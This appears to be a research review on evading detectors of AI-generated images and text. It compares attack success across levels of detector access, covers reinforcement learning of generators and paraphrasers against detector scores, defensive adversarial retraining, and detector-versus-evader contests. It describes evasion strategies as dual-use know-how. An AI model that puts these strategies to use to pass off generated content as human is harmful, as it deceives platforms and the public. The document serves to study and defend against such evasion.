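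In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) separately tested what happens when an attacker doesn't know a detector's method and when the attacker doesn't know which generator's images it was trained on. They trained three kinds of reconstruction-based detector on images from each of four generators and tested each of the twelve detectors on 10,000 images. Attackers with full access to a detector reduced its accuracy to nearly 0%. When the attacker knew the method but developed the attack on a detector trained on another generator's images, it still succeeded in almost every pairing. The attack also succeeded when the attacker knew the generator but developed it on a detector that used a different method.

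With neither known, average accuracy was about 50%, which Jiang and colleagues present as the level of random guessing. The altered images pushed the detector into giving the same verdict for everything, and since half of the test images were genuine, a constant verdict is right half the time. Every fake passes if that verdict is "real", and none does if it is "fake". Average accuracy is 50% in both cases, so this result is weaker evidence about evasion than the other three.

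Jiang and colleagues also tried to repair the detectors by training them on altered images (adversarial training). One detection method's accuracy under attack still stayed between 0% and 3.4%. Another recovered to 90% on images from one generator, but only to between 23% and 39% on images from the other three. A defender who learns of the weakness can therefore fix it only for some detection methods and some generators.

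### Public advice and no knowledge of the detector

All of the attacks so far require skill in machine learning. In October 2026, Li, Jiang and colleagues asked in *WildFakeToolBench* what someone without that skill could do by following advice on the open web. Their imagined forger has web search, a general-purpose chatbot to turn advice into code, and an ordinary computer, but does not know which detector is in use.

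Li and colleagues automated the whole process. Their software searched forums, photography blogs, image-tool sites and similar places, and kept 220 sources from 142 web domains. Some discuss evading detectors, while others only describe photographic editing. A language model extracted 204 methods, removed duplicates to leave 169, and wrote a small program for each. Of these programs, 156 passed checks that they ran and did not distort images too badly. They cover broad kinds of editing, such as adjusting colour or imitating the marks that a camera leaves. Li and colleagues did not use a detector's verdict to improve any of the tools while building them.

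Li and colleagues then made 105 test images by giving 21 prompts to five generators, and ran every tool against six detectors. For each image, the language model proposed five settings of the tool in advance. They threw out any version that differed too much from the original on a standard measure of structural similarity, and counted a success if any remaining version passed as real. They left out images that the detector had already missed, so their success rate matches the usual definition of attack success rate, except that it allows several attempts.

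| Detector | Images caught before alteration (of 105) | Success of the best tool | Success of the average tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 46% | 3% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 25% | 5% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 47% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 67% | 22% |
| Community Forensics | 48 | 96% | 22% |
| AIDE | 85 | 100% | 23% |

Most of these are specialised detectors, but GPT-5.6 Luna is a general-purpose OpenAI model that Li and colleagues asked for a verdict. The first column matters because a detector may miss fakes that nobody has altered. Community Forensics missed 57 of the 105 unaltered fakes, so a forger would often have needed no tool to evade it.

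The "any of five" rule requires that the attacker can see the detector's verdicts. The threat model allows this by letting the attacker submit images and see a yes or no, without a score. The experiment therefore tests an attacker who has very limited query access and no knowledge of how the detector works. Someone who posts a single version without checking it will do worse. If a tool succeeds on 25% of images in five attempts, one version chosen at random passes between 5% and 25% of the time, depending on how many of the five work for each image.

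The gap between the best tool and the average one shows roughly how much testing against a detector helps a forger. Nobody can tell in advance which of the 156 tools will work best on an unknown detector. A forger who picks one at random can expect to get 3% of images past FakeVLM, while one who has tested them all on FakeVLM can choose the tool that gets 46% past it. The best tool varied by detector, so practising on a different one may not help much. The tool that did best against SIDA-13B got 25% of images past it but only 4% past FakeVLM. A forger with some judgment would presumably do better than a random choice, so the gap probably overstates how much testing helps.

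Li and colleagues report that, for each detector, the best of their 156 tools beat the best of six image-processing methods from the research literature. This is less impressive than it sounds, because having more tools to choose from gives them an advantage even if their typical tool is no better.

Li and colleagues also chose eight of the strongest tools and tried every combination of them, which gave up to 1,275 versions of each image. Against every detector, more than 80% of the images had at least one version that passed. That figure is an upper limit, because the eight tools were picked for doing well on these same images, and a forger would need to submit up to 1,275 versions to find one that passes. A service that suspended accounts after a few dozen rejected uploads would stop most such searches. Applying more tools to the same image did not reliably help. Against FakeVLM, for example,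 chains of four edits worked best.

These tools are a useful baseline for the marginal question. The advice is already public, so some evasion will happen whether or not the developer releases a new detector. However, the baseline isn't entirely independent of past releases, because people who recommend ways to get past detectors may well have tried them on public detectors.

### Commercial detectors

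Commercial detection services provide the most realistic test of secrecy because outsiders have never had their weights, but there is little evidence on them. Eddoubi and colleagues submitted 50 fakes to two services, before and after using their seven public detectors to alter the fakes. The alterations cut the number caught from 33 to none at Sightengine, but only from 30 to 22 at Hive.

A larger test on Hive shows again how much the choice of measure matters. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, altered 200 images using four public detectors as surrogates. Hive's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.74 on one collection and from 0.98 to 0.79 on the other, and the company confirmed the results. But at the threshold that Hive recommends, it still caught 82% of the altered fakes in the second collection. Much of the drop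 in AUROC there came from errors on genuine images, which the researchers had also altered. Hive classified only 69% of those correctly. Weaker alterations let more fakes through, because strong ones left marks that Hive detected as artificial. A forger would have had to find the right strength, which is hard without feedback.

The services' restrictions partly explain why such tests are small. *AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tested commercial detectors on only 200 images because queries were limited to 100 a day and each image had to be uploaded by hand. The same restrictions would slow a forger down. Commercial detectors also change while researchers study them. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) used 105 images to test a simple trick, posted on Reddit, against Hive. Over two months, the trick became less effective. They suggest that the company may have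 trained the detector on altered images or updated it for other reasons.

### Access against success

The table sets out the main results from most access to least.

| What the attacker had | Study | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Carlini and Farid | One image detector | AUROC fell from about 0.96 to 0.0005 |
| Weights | Eddoubi and colleagues | Seven image detectors | AUROC fell to between 0.00 and 0.05 |
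| Weights | Hussain and colleagues | Two video detectors | 98% and 99.5% of compressed frames passed |
| The shared method and a public autoencoder | Demchenko and colleagues | Three reconstruction-based detectors | AUROC fell to 0.5 or lower |
| Numerical scores, about 2,150 queries per frame | Hussain and colleagues | The same two video detectors | 84% and 78% of compressed frames passed |
| A surrogate of similar design | Carlini and Farid | The same image detector | AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.22 |
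| Six surrogates | Eddoubi and colleagues | Each of the seven image detectors in turn | AUROC fell by 55% to 98% |
| Seven surrogates | Eddoubi and colleagues | Nine outside detectors | AUROC fell by 13% to 81% |
| Surrogates only | Wang and colleagues | One detector of unusual design | 12% to 18% of altered fakes passed |
| Four surrogates | Mavali and colleagues | Hive | AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.74 and from 0.98 to 0.79 |
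| Public advice and yes-or-no verdicts | Li and colleagues | Six image detectors | Best tool 25% to 100%, average tool 3% to 23% |

The results in the last column are not directly comparable because the experiments used different measures and different limits on image quality. Some rows count frames or images that pass, while others give a change in AUROC, which cannot be converted into a number of fakes without the underlying scores. Li and colleagues rejected anything below 0.75 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The altered images of Eddoubi and colleagues averaged 0.63 on the same measure at the middle strength, so many of them would have failed that check.

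Comparisons within a study are safer because the detector and the fakes stay the same. Carlini and Farid, Hussain and colleagues, and Eddoubi and colleagues each made such a comparison, and in all three studies attackers did better with full access to the detector than with partial access. The advantage ranged from almost nothing to nearly half of the detector's performance. But these experiments used research detectors that outsiders could already download, and attackers without the target's weights usually had a closely related detector to work with.

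A better experiment would test one commercial detector on one set of fakes, with a fixed image-quality limit, and give attackers first the detector's weights, then only its scores, then only its verdicts, and finally nothing. Outsiders can run the last three parts within the service's query limits, but the first needs the cooperation of the company that holds the weights.

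## Experiments that train generators against detectors

The attacks described so far alter finished fakes one at a time. If publishing detectors helps forgers on a large scale, it more likely does so by letting developers train generators against the detectors, because many people can use the same generator.

### How a score becomes a reward

These experiments use reinforcement learning, which trains a generator to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. The rewards come from a detector. Suppose a language model writes four versions of a paragraph, and a detector puts their probabilities of being AI-written at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The reward is one minus that probability, so the versions earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, with an average of 0.3. Training then makes the model more likely to write like the two versions above the average and less likely to write like the two below it. In a simpler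 variant, the model writes two versions, and training favors the one the detector rates less likely to be AI-written.

Either way, training needs only the detector's scores, unlike a generative adversarial network, whose generator learns from how the discriminator's output responds to each small change in its input. An attacker can therefore train a generator with query access alone, if the detector's owner allows thousands of queries. An attacker who has the weights doesn't face that limit.

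A generator can also earn a high score by producing rubbish that the detector has never seen. To discourage this, researchers usually maximise

E[r(y)] − β·KL(new model, original model),

where r(y) is the reward for output y, KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving.

### An image model trained to look real

AI portraits often have overly smooth skin with an oily sheen. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove such flaws by training an open image model, FLUX.1-dev, against two published detectors. One detects visible faults, and the other detects faint patterns of frequency and noise. The training also rewarded images for matching the prompt.

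The researchers tested the generated images with two models not used in training: Effort, a specialised detector, and GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they prompted to look for visible flaws. Both rated how likely the images were to be real, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 also compared generated images with real photographs and chose the more realistic of each pair.

| Model | Trained against detectors | Effort's rating | GPT-5's rating | Wins against real photographs |
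|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
| FLUX-Krea | No | 18.4 | 79.4 | 37.6% |
| SRPO | No | 24.7 | 81.3 | 40.7% |
| RealGen | Yes | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |

RealGen's rating from GPT-5 more than doubled, but SRPO and FLUX-Krea achieved most of that gain without a detector. SRPO learned from human preferences, and FLUX-Krea from hand-picked images and annotators' choices. With FLUX.1-dev as the baseline for all three, RealGen gained 50 points with GPT-5 and SRPO gained 38, which leaves about 12 points, or a quarter of RealGen's gain, for the detectors. In the comparison with real photographs, the detectors account for less than 3 of 31 points. Their share is larger on Effort's scores, at 7 of 17 points if RealGen is compared with SRPO and 13 of 17 if it is compared with FLUX-Krea.

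Even what remains may not be due entirely to the detectors, because RealGen had ordinary fine-tuning before the detector training began. When Ye and colleagues replaced the detectors with two standard models of human preference, GPT-5's ratings stayed at 45 and 39. If those versions had the same preliminary fine-tuning, that fine-tuning cannot explain much of what remains.

The training improved the images' appearance far more than it hid signs that they were generated. Effort still rated the average image more likely fake than real, at 31.7. One of the two detectors used as a reward also held up fairly well, with its rating rising only from 21 to 38. A forger trying to pass a detector would presumably have optimized that score harder, but Ye and colleagues wanted realism. People with no interest in evasion may thus make detection harder by making better images.

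RealGen probably did not depend on the detectors being published, because its team includes people who helped build both reward detectors and could have used them unpublished. Other teams can build their own critic. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward built to penalise structural flaws in generated images, which, like RealGen's detectors, made the images more realistic.

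### Text models trained to pass

Research on text generation has aimed to evade detectors from the start. Kumarage, Sheth and colleagues (2023) used a detector's output as a reward in *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?*, but only to tune a short learned prefix to the prompt, leaving the language model unchanged. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) reported the first clear result for a retrained model in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*. They had Llama-2, an open model from Meta, write pairs of passages, used a detector to pick the more human-looking passage in each pair, and trained the model to prefer the passages it picked.

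Training a language model for less than a day against an open detector from OpenAI lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63, with little damage to the model's general ability in English. Loosening the limit on how much training could change the model lowered the AUROC to 0.30. With the loosest limit, a model trained against the commercial service GPTZero wrote nonsense.

The effect on other detectors matters more for release. Training against OpenAI's open detector cut the AUROC of Originality, a commercial service, from 0.99 to 0.69. Training against Originality itself lowered it only slightly further, to 0.62. The open detector was nearly as useful against this closed service as direct access to it, probably because both use a similar type of network. It helped little against three other commercial services, whose AUROC changed by 0.07 or less and rose in two cases. Nicks and colleagues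 report an average fall of 0.15 across commercial detectors, but the figures in their table give an average of 0.075, nearly all of it from Originality.

When a detector was harder to train against, the resulting generator tended to evade other detectors better. A possible explanation is that good detectors rely on features they share. The pattern would mean that the best detectors are the riskiest to publish, but it rests on five open detectors and excludes a sixth as an outlier.

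Keeping the weights secret offered limited protection. About 10,000 queries were enough for a marked effect, and they typically cost less than $150 on the commercial services in the study. In a test modelled on a creative-writing class, Originality initially detected 89% of a small chat model's stories, with a 1% false positive rate. Detection fell to 32% after the model was trained against Originality's scores for one round, and to 23% after a second.

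Retraining the generator requires its weights, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not release. David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, avoided this requirement by training a small, separate model that can paraphrase text from any source. They trained six versions, each against a different detector, and tested every version on all six detectors. Two of the detectors were open and four were commercial services that sell access by query.

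Training paraphrasers on open detectors helped them evade commercial services much less than training them on queries to another commercial service. Before any rewriting, an average of 10% of the AI texts passed the four commercial services. The paraphraser trained on OpenAI's open detector lowered that share to 4%, and the one trained on the other open detector raised it to 27%. The paraphrasers trained on commercial services got an average of 50% to 95% of texts past the three services they had not trained on. OpenAI's detector was outdated and had missed all the AI texts in the test before they were rewritten, so there was probably little to learn from it.

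This result conflicts with the earlier finding that no text got past Originality after generators were trained against OpenAI's detector. Originality may have improved between the two tests, or the results may differ because newer language models wrote the test texts.

Roughly half of AuthorMist's improvement over unaltered text came from learning to paraphrase, not from training against a detector. On average, about 32% of unaltered texts got past the six detectors. This rose to 65% with a version that David and Gervais trained on the same data without a detector's reward, and to 95% with the best version trained with one. The success rates also depend on each detector's verdict threshold. Originality let 94% of the rewritten texts through, but its AUROC was still 0.80, so a stricter threshold would have caught more of them while also producing more false accusations.

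### Training against two detectors at once

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a paraphraser against two open detectors together, then tested it on those two and on two others not used in training. They tested on 14,656 AI texts and set each detector's threshold using 15,310 human texts. The table shows the share of AI texts each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Used in training | No rewriting | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
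|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Mean | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

The paper's headline success rate of 97.6% counts every AI text that passes as human, but 55% already passed unmodified. Detection fell by 43 points, of which ordinary paraphrasing with no detector involved accounts for 17 and training against a detector accounts for the other 26. The result for MAGE is the most impressive because MAGE was the only strong detector of the four, the paraphraser had never trained against it, and plain paraphrasing barely reduced its detection rate.

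The other three detectors were weak. OpenAI's detector was trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiment ran Binoculars on two versions of GPT-2, and Fast-DetectGPT on another small, early model. All four detectors were open research models, so the study gives no evidence about current commercial services.

StealthRL's rewriting also damaged the text. An AI judge rated its writing 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the plain paraphrase. On an automatic test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, StealthRL scored 0.32 and the plain paraphrase scored 0.97. Ranganath and Ramesh therefore present it as a stress test rather than an equal substitute for good paraphrasing. A propagandist who needs large amounts of passable text might accept the loss, but a student with one essay to submit probably would not. In the same evaluation, a version of AuthorMist trained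 only on OpenAI's detector kept more of the meaning, but the detectors still caught 20% of its output, not far below the 28% for a plain paraphrase.

### Evasion without a published detector

The text experiments so far show how a detector helps a forger, but a forger could also train a model to imitate human writing directly. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on about 7,000 pairs of texts. Each pair had one text by a human and one by the model on the same topic, with the human text always marked as better. The simplest version of the experiment didn't use a detector in training.

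Detection of the model's news articles still fell sharply. At a 5% false positive rate, the share MAGE caught fell from 99.7% to 5.7%. At a 1% rate, another detector's share fell from 31% to 0.1%. The effect was much smaller on scientific abstracts, where detectors lost about 5 percentage points of performance on average, so imitation may work well only for some kinds of writing. Even so, a forger flooding the web with news-like text could make these detectors much less effective without having access to any of them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) similarly lowers detectability by adjusting a model's style as it writes, and uses detectors only to measure the effect.

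Training against a published detector can even be the less effective choice. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, trained three open models against Fast-DetectGPT. This lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, and that of Binoculars, which works in a similar way, from 0.66 to 0.34. The AUROC of a detector based on writing style fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and training directly against that detector was no more effective. The style detector had the advantage of comparing each text with 100 samples from the original model, but a detector that used the same samples to compare meaning instead of style scored only 0.67 before any attack.

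Rivera Soto and colleagues eventually beat the style-based detector with a paraphraser that copies the style of a particular human author. They trained it against a detector they had built themselves to recognise the paraphraser's output. Given enough documents to assess together, the detectors could again distinguish its writing from human writing, as the theory of repeated samples predicts.

A published detector therefore seems to help forgers most when it works well, when it resembles the detector they are actually trying to evade, and when they lack the skill or data to build their own.

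### The same loop in the defender's hands

A generator that has learned to fool a detector can also supply examples for training the detector. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called PROBE. They adjust an image generator until it produces realistic pictures that the detector misses, then retrain the detector on those pictures. Over seven benchmarks, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on real images and on fakes) rose from 63.5% to 78.1% for one detector and from 87.4% to 93.9% for a stronger one.

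On five of the benchmarks, PROBE's pictures added 13.1 points to the weaker detector's accuracy, while extra pictures that the generator made in the ordinary way added 4.6, so more training data alone does not explain the gain. Most of the benefit came in the first round, and two more rounds added 1.3 and 0.7 points. Cao and colleagues also found that pictures made to fool three different detectors were largely of the same kinds. A defender can therefore find most of the weak spots with one detector, but a forger who practises on a published detector may find them too.

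In *SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an image editor learns to alter real photographs so that a detector misjudges them. The detector retrains on the results, and the editor starts again against the improved detector. Over three rounds of detector training, accuracy on the main benchmark rose from 69.6% to 79.5%. The first round used an editor that had not yet learned to fool a detector. The two later rounds added 7.4 points, while longer training on the original set of edits added 2.2, so about 5 points of the gain came from training against an editor that adapted.

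The training loop failed when Bao and colleagues stopped requiring the editor to make the requested edit. The editor began to change the photographs less, and the detector then learned to classify realistic pictures as fake, recognising only 38% of genuine photographs as genuine. Even in the successful version, the detector accepts only 70% of genuine photographs and catches 89% of fakes. On a platform where 1% of uploads are fake, only about 3% of the images it flagged would be fake.

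These gains cannot be compared directly with the losses in the attack experiments. StealthRL cut the share of AI texts its detectors caught at 1% false positives by 43 points. PROBE raised accuracy on images by 15 and 6.5 points, and SPARED raised it by 10, both at a threshold that allows many more false alarms. StealthRL also attacked detectors that nobody retrained afterwards, while the PROBE and SPARED benchmarks consist mostly of fakes from generators that were not trained to evade detection. A detector can therefore get better at recognising ordinary fakes from new generators and still be just as easy to train against.

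The best hint that such training also helps against deliberate evasion comes from RADAR, a text detector trained against a paraphraser. When Pedrotti and colleagues trained a model to imitate human news writing, RADAR still caught 62% of its articles at a 1% false positive rate, down from 93%, while the two other trained detectors in the comparison caught almost none. In a variant that chose the training pairs by their linguistic features, RADAR caught 32%. RADAR therefore kept some of its ability to detect articles under an attack it had not been trained on, though it had also started out much stronger than the other two at that false positive rate.

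Attackers depend on publication more than defenders do. A company can run this loop on a detector it keeps private, because it needs only that detector and a generator it can retrain. A forger needs at least the scores of a detector that resembles the target, or the means to build one. Publication would help defenders mainly by letting outsiders find and repair weaknesses that the builder missed. A builder could also harden a detector this way before publishing it, but neither PROBE nor SPARED was then tested against a new generator trained to beat the hardened detector.

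## Contests between detector builders and evaders

Most of the attacks described so far, including StealthRL, targeted detectors that nobody fixed afterwards. Contests can let both sides adapt while an organiser scores the results. Only detector builders competed in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, but two text contests have also recruited people to evade the detectors.

### The rules of the Voight-Kampff task

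The Voight-Kampff task tests how well software can tell human writing from AI-generated text. Two groups at CLEF, a European conference for testing language technology, have run it every year since 2024. PAN, a workshop on text forensics, recruits the detector builders, and ELOQUENT, which tests language models, recruits the evaders. The organisers choose passages by human authors, have ChatGPT summarise them, and give the evaders only the summaries (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*). An evader's system turns each summary into a text of about 500 words. The builders submit finished software, and the organisers run it on the evaders' texts, the human originals and a larger collection of their own.

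Evaders cannot see or query the current year's detectors. After each contest, the organisers publish data and baseline detectors, and most builders describe their systems in papers. This is close to the exposure level that Leibowicz and colleagues call a published but untrained model, because the next year's evaders can rebuild an old detector and practise on it. The contests can therefore show whether evasion developed against old detectors transfers to new ones, and how soon builders repair a weakness that has become public. They can't show how much publishing detectors increases evasion, because every evader has the same access. To measure that, the organisers would have to give past detectors to some evaders and withhold them from others.

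Unlike forgers, contestants want a high rank, and their texts only have to pass a detector, not persuade a reader. *Residuals of Humanity* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the method that won in 2025 produced awkward phrasing, repetition and grammatical errors. Few evaders take part in the contest. Three of 35 registered teams submitted texts in 2024 and five of 49 did in 2025, while builders entered 30 detectors in 2024 and 24 in 2025.

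### A jump in evasion between 2024 and 2025

*UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) gives the best evader's "fool rate" as 0.049 in 2024 and 0.654 in 2025. The fool rate is roughly the share of AI texts that pass as human, averaged over the competing detectors, and it includes texts that would have passed without any attempt at evasion. The official 2025 figure, in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is slightly lower, at 0.626. The difference may come from a scoring error that the organisers corrected after an earlier draft.

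A change in the rules probably explains part of the jump. In 2024 each detector received one human text and one AI text and had to pick out the human one, so it only needed to give the AI text the higher score. In 2025 it had to classify each text separately. A detector that scores a human text at 0.1 and an AI text at 0.3 gets the pair right, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would classify the AI text as human under the 2025 rules.

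But better evasion must explain some of the 2025 result. One team entered two versions of its method, both using the same language model, and their fool rates were 0.280 and 0.626. Another team's four methods had fool rates from 0.083 to 0.618. The way evaders prompted a model and reworked its output therefore made a large difference, even without a better model.

An average over 24 detectors is also a poor guide to the best of them. Most detectors scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the evaders' texts (1 is perfect), but the overall winner, mdok, did much better. Its builders, Macko, Moro and Srba, had disguised some of the training texts and chosen the version of the detector that worked best on unfamiliar data. A platform that used mdok would have faced far less evasion than 0.626 suggests.

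However, the detectors wrongly flagged about 15% of the human originals on average. Bevendorff and colleagues blame two unusual texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, but two texts out of 22 can account for at most 9 of those 15 percentage points. If the builders had set their thresholds to flag only 1% of human texts, even more AI texts would probably have passed.

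### Repairing last year's weakness

Builders can quickly stop a published evasion method by training on examples of it. Galat and Rizoiu had four language models write on each of 66 contest topics in five ways, including plain output and the two best methods from 2025, which produced 1,320 texts. A detector trained on the contest's 2025 data had an AUROC of 0.9994 on ordinary test items, but it missed 96% to 99% of the texts that three of the models wrote with the winning 2025 method, and 57% of the fourth model's.

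They then trained a new detector on their own AI texts and tested it on genres left out of its training. It mistook no more than 2.5% of the texts written with the winning method for human writing. A version trained without any texts from that method mistook 1.5%, although its training included texts from closely related methods.

The new detector seems to have had its own serious weakness in catching plain AI text. Galat and Rizoiu report that it caught texts that used the winning method more often than plain output, by 50 to 74 percentage points depending on the model. Since it passed 2.5% or less of the texts that used the method, this implies that it passed between 51% and 77% of the plain AI texts. If so, a platform would have to run it alongside the old detector, not in place of it.

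Changes of style were harder to counter. Galat and Rizoiu had Claude Opus 4.7 write about 20 topics in various unusual styles, and about 80% of the texts in one literary style got past the retrained detector. They predicted that adding about 1,000 human passages in a similar style to the training data would cut that share to 20% or less, but it rose to 85%. They conclude that retraining can stop superficial disguises, but that moving a text well outside a detector's training data reliably defeats the detector.

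The experiment leaves open whether builders can repair this weakness. Galat and Rizoiu added only human writing in the new style, whereas they had stopped the 2025 method by training on AI texts. The contest's public training data contain about 7,300 human passages of literary prose and about as many AI imitations. The retrained detector was trained on human examples from that collection but AI examples from elsewhere, so it may have learned to treat a literary style as a sign of human authorship. Adding more human passages in that style would then make the detector worse. AI texts that imitated human passages from the same collection almost never passed, which doesn't fit this explanation well, but those passages may have come from other genres.

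Detectors trained on the full public collection, including the imitations, caught most of the texts in that literary style. The table shows the share of Claude's texts that passed each kind of detector.

| How Claude wrote | Detectors trained on the public 2025 data | Retrained detector, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Winning method of 2025 | 98% (one detector) | 0% |
| A literary style | 19% (average of three) | 85% |
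| A very simple style | 93% (average of three) | 0% |
| An unusual narrative form | 97% to 100% (three detectors) | 65% |

Using both kinds of detector would cause more false alarms but stop most of the evasion in the first three rows. The exception is the narrative form, which Galat and Rizoiu arrived at after noticing which of their earlier attempts had come closest to beating both kinds. It failed on a topic that called for an argumentative essay, where the retrained detector flagged all 14 texts. It would also be little use for faking a news report, because readers would notice the odd form even if no detector flagged the text.

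### The 2026 results

Galat and Rizoiu's team took the first five places among evaders in 2026. The organisers had changed the measure by then, so the scores can't be compared with the fool rates of earlier years. Lower scores are now better for evaders, and the score is no longer the share of texts that pass.

The winning entry scored 0.144 and relied mainly on the unusual narrative form. Galat and Rizoiu produced many texts and, for each topic, preferred the one that did best against whichever of eight detectors was hardest to fool. They had trained four of the detectors themselves, and the other four used existing language models. They therefore needed the contest's public training data but not the weights of any rival's detector.

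The official ranking also raises doubts about how fast builders respond. The third-placed entry (score 0.197) has almost the same name that Galat and Rizoiu use for the winning 2025 method, and the ninth-placed entry (0.499) has a name that matches their literary style. If the names are accurate, a method that had been public for months still worked against the 2026 detectors, although retraining could have stopped it. The literary style, which had easily beaten the retrained detector, did much worse against the detectors that builders entered.

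Builders also have to cope with distribution shift, which can make a detector's threshold fail even when no one is trying to evade it. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a detector that scored 0.979 on the 2025 test set and 0.891 on the 2026 one, where it came seventh. Another version ranked the 2026 texts nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.880, but scored only 0.475 on a measure close to ordinary accuracy, because its threshold no longer fell between the scores of AI and human texts.

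### Practising on last year's winner

Tommasel and Rodriguez tested more directly whether practising on a published detector helps against its successors. For their 2026 entry, SHADE, they rebuilt mdok from its published description and trained it on the contest's public data. They had to use a much smaller language model in their copy because they were short of computer memory. The copy still scored 99% on the 2025 validation texts, on a measure that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms. They then used its output as the reward for retraining Llama 3.2, a small open model.

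Before this training, one of Llama's 66 texts passed the copy, and afterwards 65 did (98.5%). Both times, the system could write up to ten versions of a text and keep the one that the copy rated most human. With a single attempt, 39 of the 66 passed (59%), so a good part of the result came from checking each version against the detector. The model had also apparently trained on the topics it was tested on, which would have made the test easier. Tommasel and Rodriguez used the topics from all three years for training, and those add up to 66, the same as the number of texts.

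The training also shortened the average text from 551 words to 374, made the vocabulary less varied, and raised the share of repeated word pairs from 14% to 22%. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that a text can evade a detector without becoming more like human writing.

SHADE's two entries, which retrained Llama in different ways, came only sixth and seventh against the unseen detectors of 2026, with scores of 0.320 and 0.338. With one attempt per text, one had passed the copy about twice as often as the other (59% against 30%), but this advantage almost disappeared in the contest. Tommasel and Rodriguez suspect that their model had learned to exploit quirks of the copy. New topics can't explain the weaker result, because the contest's 20 topics were among those used in training.

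Still, the ranking may understate how much the training helped. Nobody entered the same Llama model without it, so there is no baseline. The team that took the first five places also used much larger language models. An entry labelled "direct" scored 0.926. If "direct" means plain model output, SHADE was far harder to detect than undisguised text.

The experiment also doesn't show how much mdok's own weights would have helped, because Tommasel and Rodriguez practised on a smaller copy with its own weaknesses. With only the detector's published description and training data, they evaded the copy almost every time, but they did not earn a top place against a new set of detectors.

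### Taking turns in the NIST pilot

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the US standards institute NIST ran over several months, with evaders and detector builders taking turns. Evaders had to summarise about 25 news articles in at most 250 words, and builders had to tell the AI summaries from human ones. NIST supplied the first AI summaries, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The evaders then had two rounds and the builders three, so the builders went last.

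Although 172 participants registered, only six teams of evaders and 11 teams of builders took part. Three of the six evader teams returned for their second round. The table shows the builders' side, with win rates from Lee and Iyer (2025), *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*.

| Detection round | Builder teams | Detector entries | Summaries tested | Detector win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
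| 1 | 11 | 50 | 104 | 52% |
| 2 | 8 | 137 | 530 | 56% |
| 3 | 6 | 161, including one from NIST | 1,683 | 76% |

Iyer and colleagues take the results as a sign that detectors generally improved, but note that each round used a different test set. The win rate may also have risen because teams dropped out. If those teams had the weakest detectors, the rate would have risen even if nobody's detector got better. One team also made 92 of the 161 entries in the last round, so its results could have greatly affected the overall rate.

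Round 3 reused all 530 summaries from round 2, and these made up almost a third of its total. Builders received scores after each submission and could enter many versions, so they may have adjusted their detectors to suit the reused summaries. NIST also ran a baseline detector on the evaders' summaries and showed them the results, which gave them limited query access to a surrogate detector.

The standard for a win was also low. An entry won against an evader if its AUROC was above 0.5 and the average squared distance between its scores for AI summaries and a perfect 1 was below 0.25. A detector that gives every AI summary 0.60 and every human summary 0.55 would win, with an AUROC of 1 and an average squared distance of 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, it would also label every human summary as AI-written.

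The averages also hide large differences between pairs of detectors and evaders. Some detectors caught nearly every evader, and some evaders fooled most detectors. In one pairing the AUROC was 0.008, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Lee and Iyer warn that the results do not necessarily apply outside the contest. They add that some detector entries were not genuine attempts, including one that gave every summary a score of 1.

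NIST scheduled a new text contest and an image watermark contest to launch in October 2026. It also plans contests between generators and detectors of images and audio. Those could show whether builders and evaders adapt in the same way with images and audio as they do with text.

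## What happened when real detectors were released or withheld

Contestants have good reason to study past detectors, but forgers may not bother. Researchers can usually only infer what forgers do from the fakes that turn up later. For faked images and video, one often-repeated story of a release that backfired is about blinking.

### The blinking test of 2018

In June 2018 a team at the University at Albany announced a way to expose face-swapped videos by checking how people blink. People in the fakes blinked oddly or not at all. In the genuine clip that illustrates the university's *Exposing Fake Videos* (2018), the software detects a blink within six seconds. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist on the team, recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Outsmarting Deepfake Video* that he and a student noticed the blinking after watching many fakes. They traced the flaw to the training pictures,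 since people rarely publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut.

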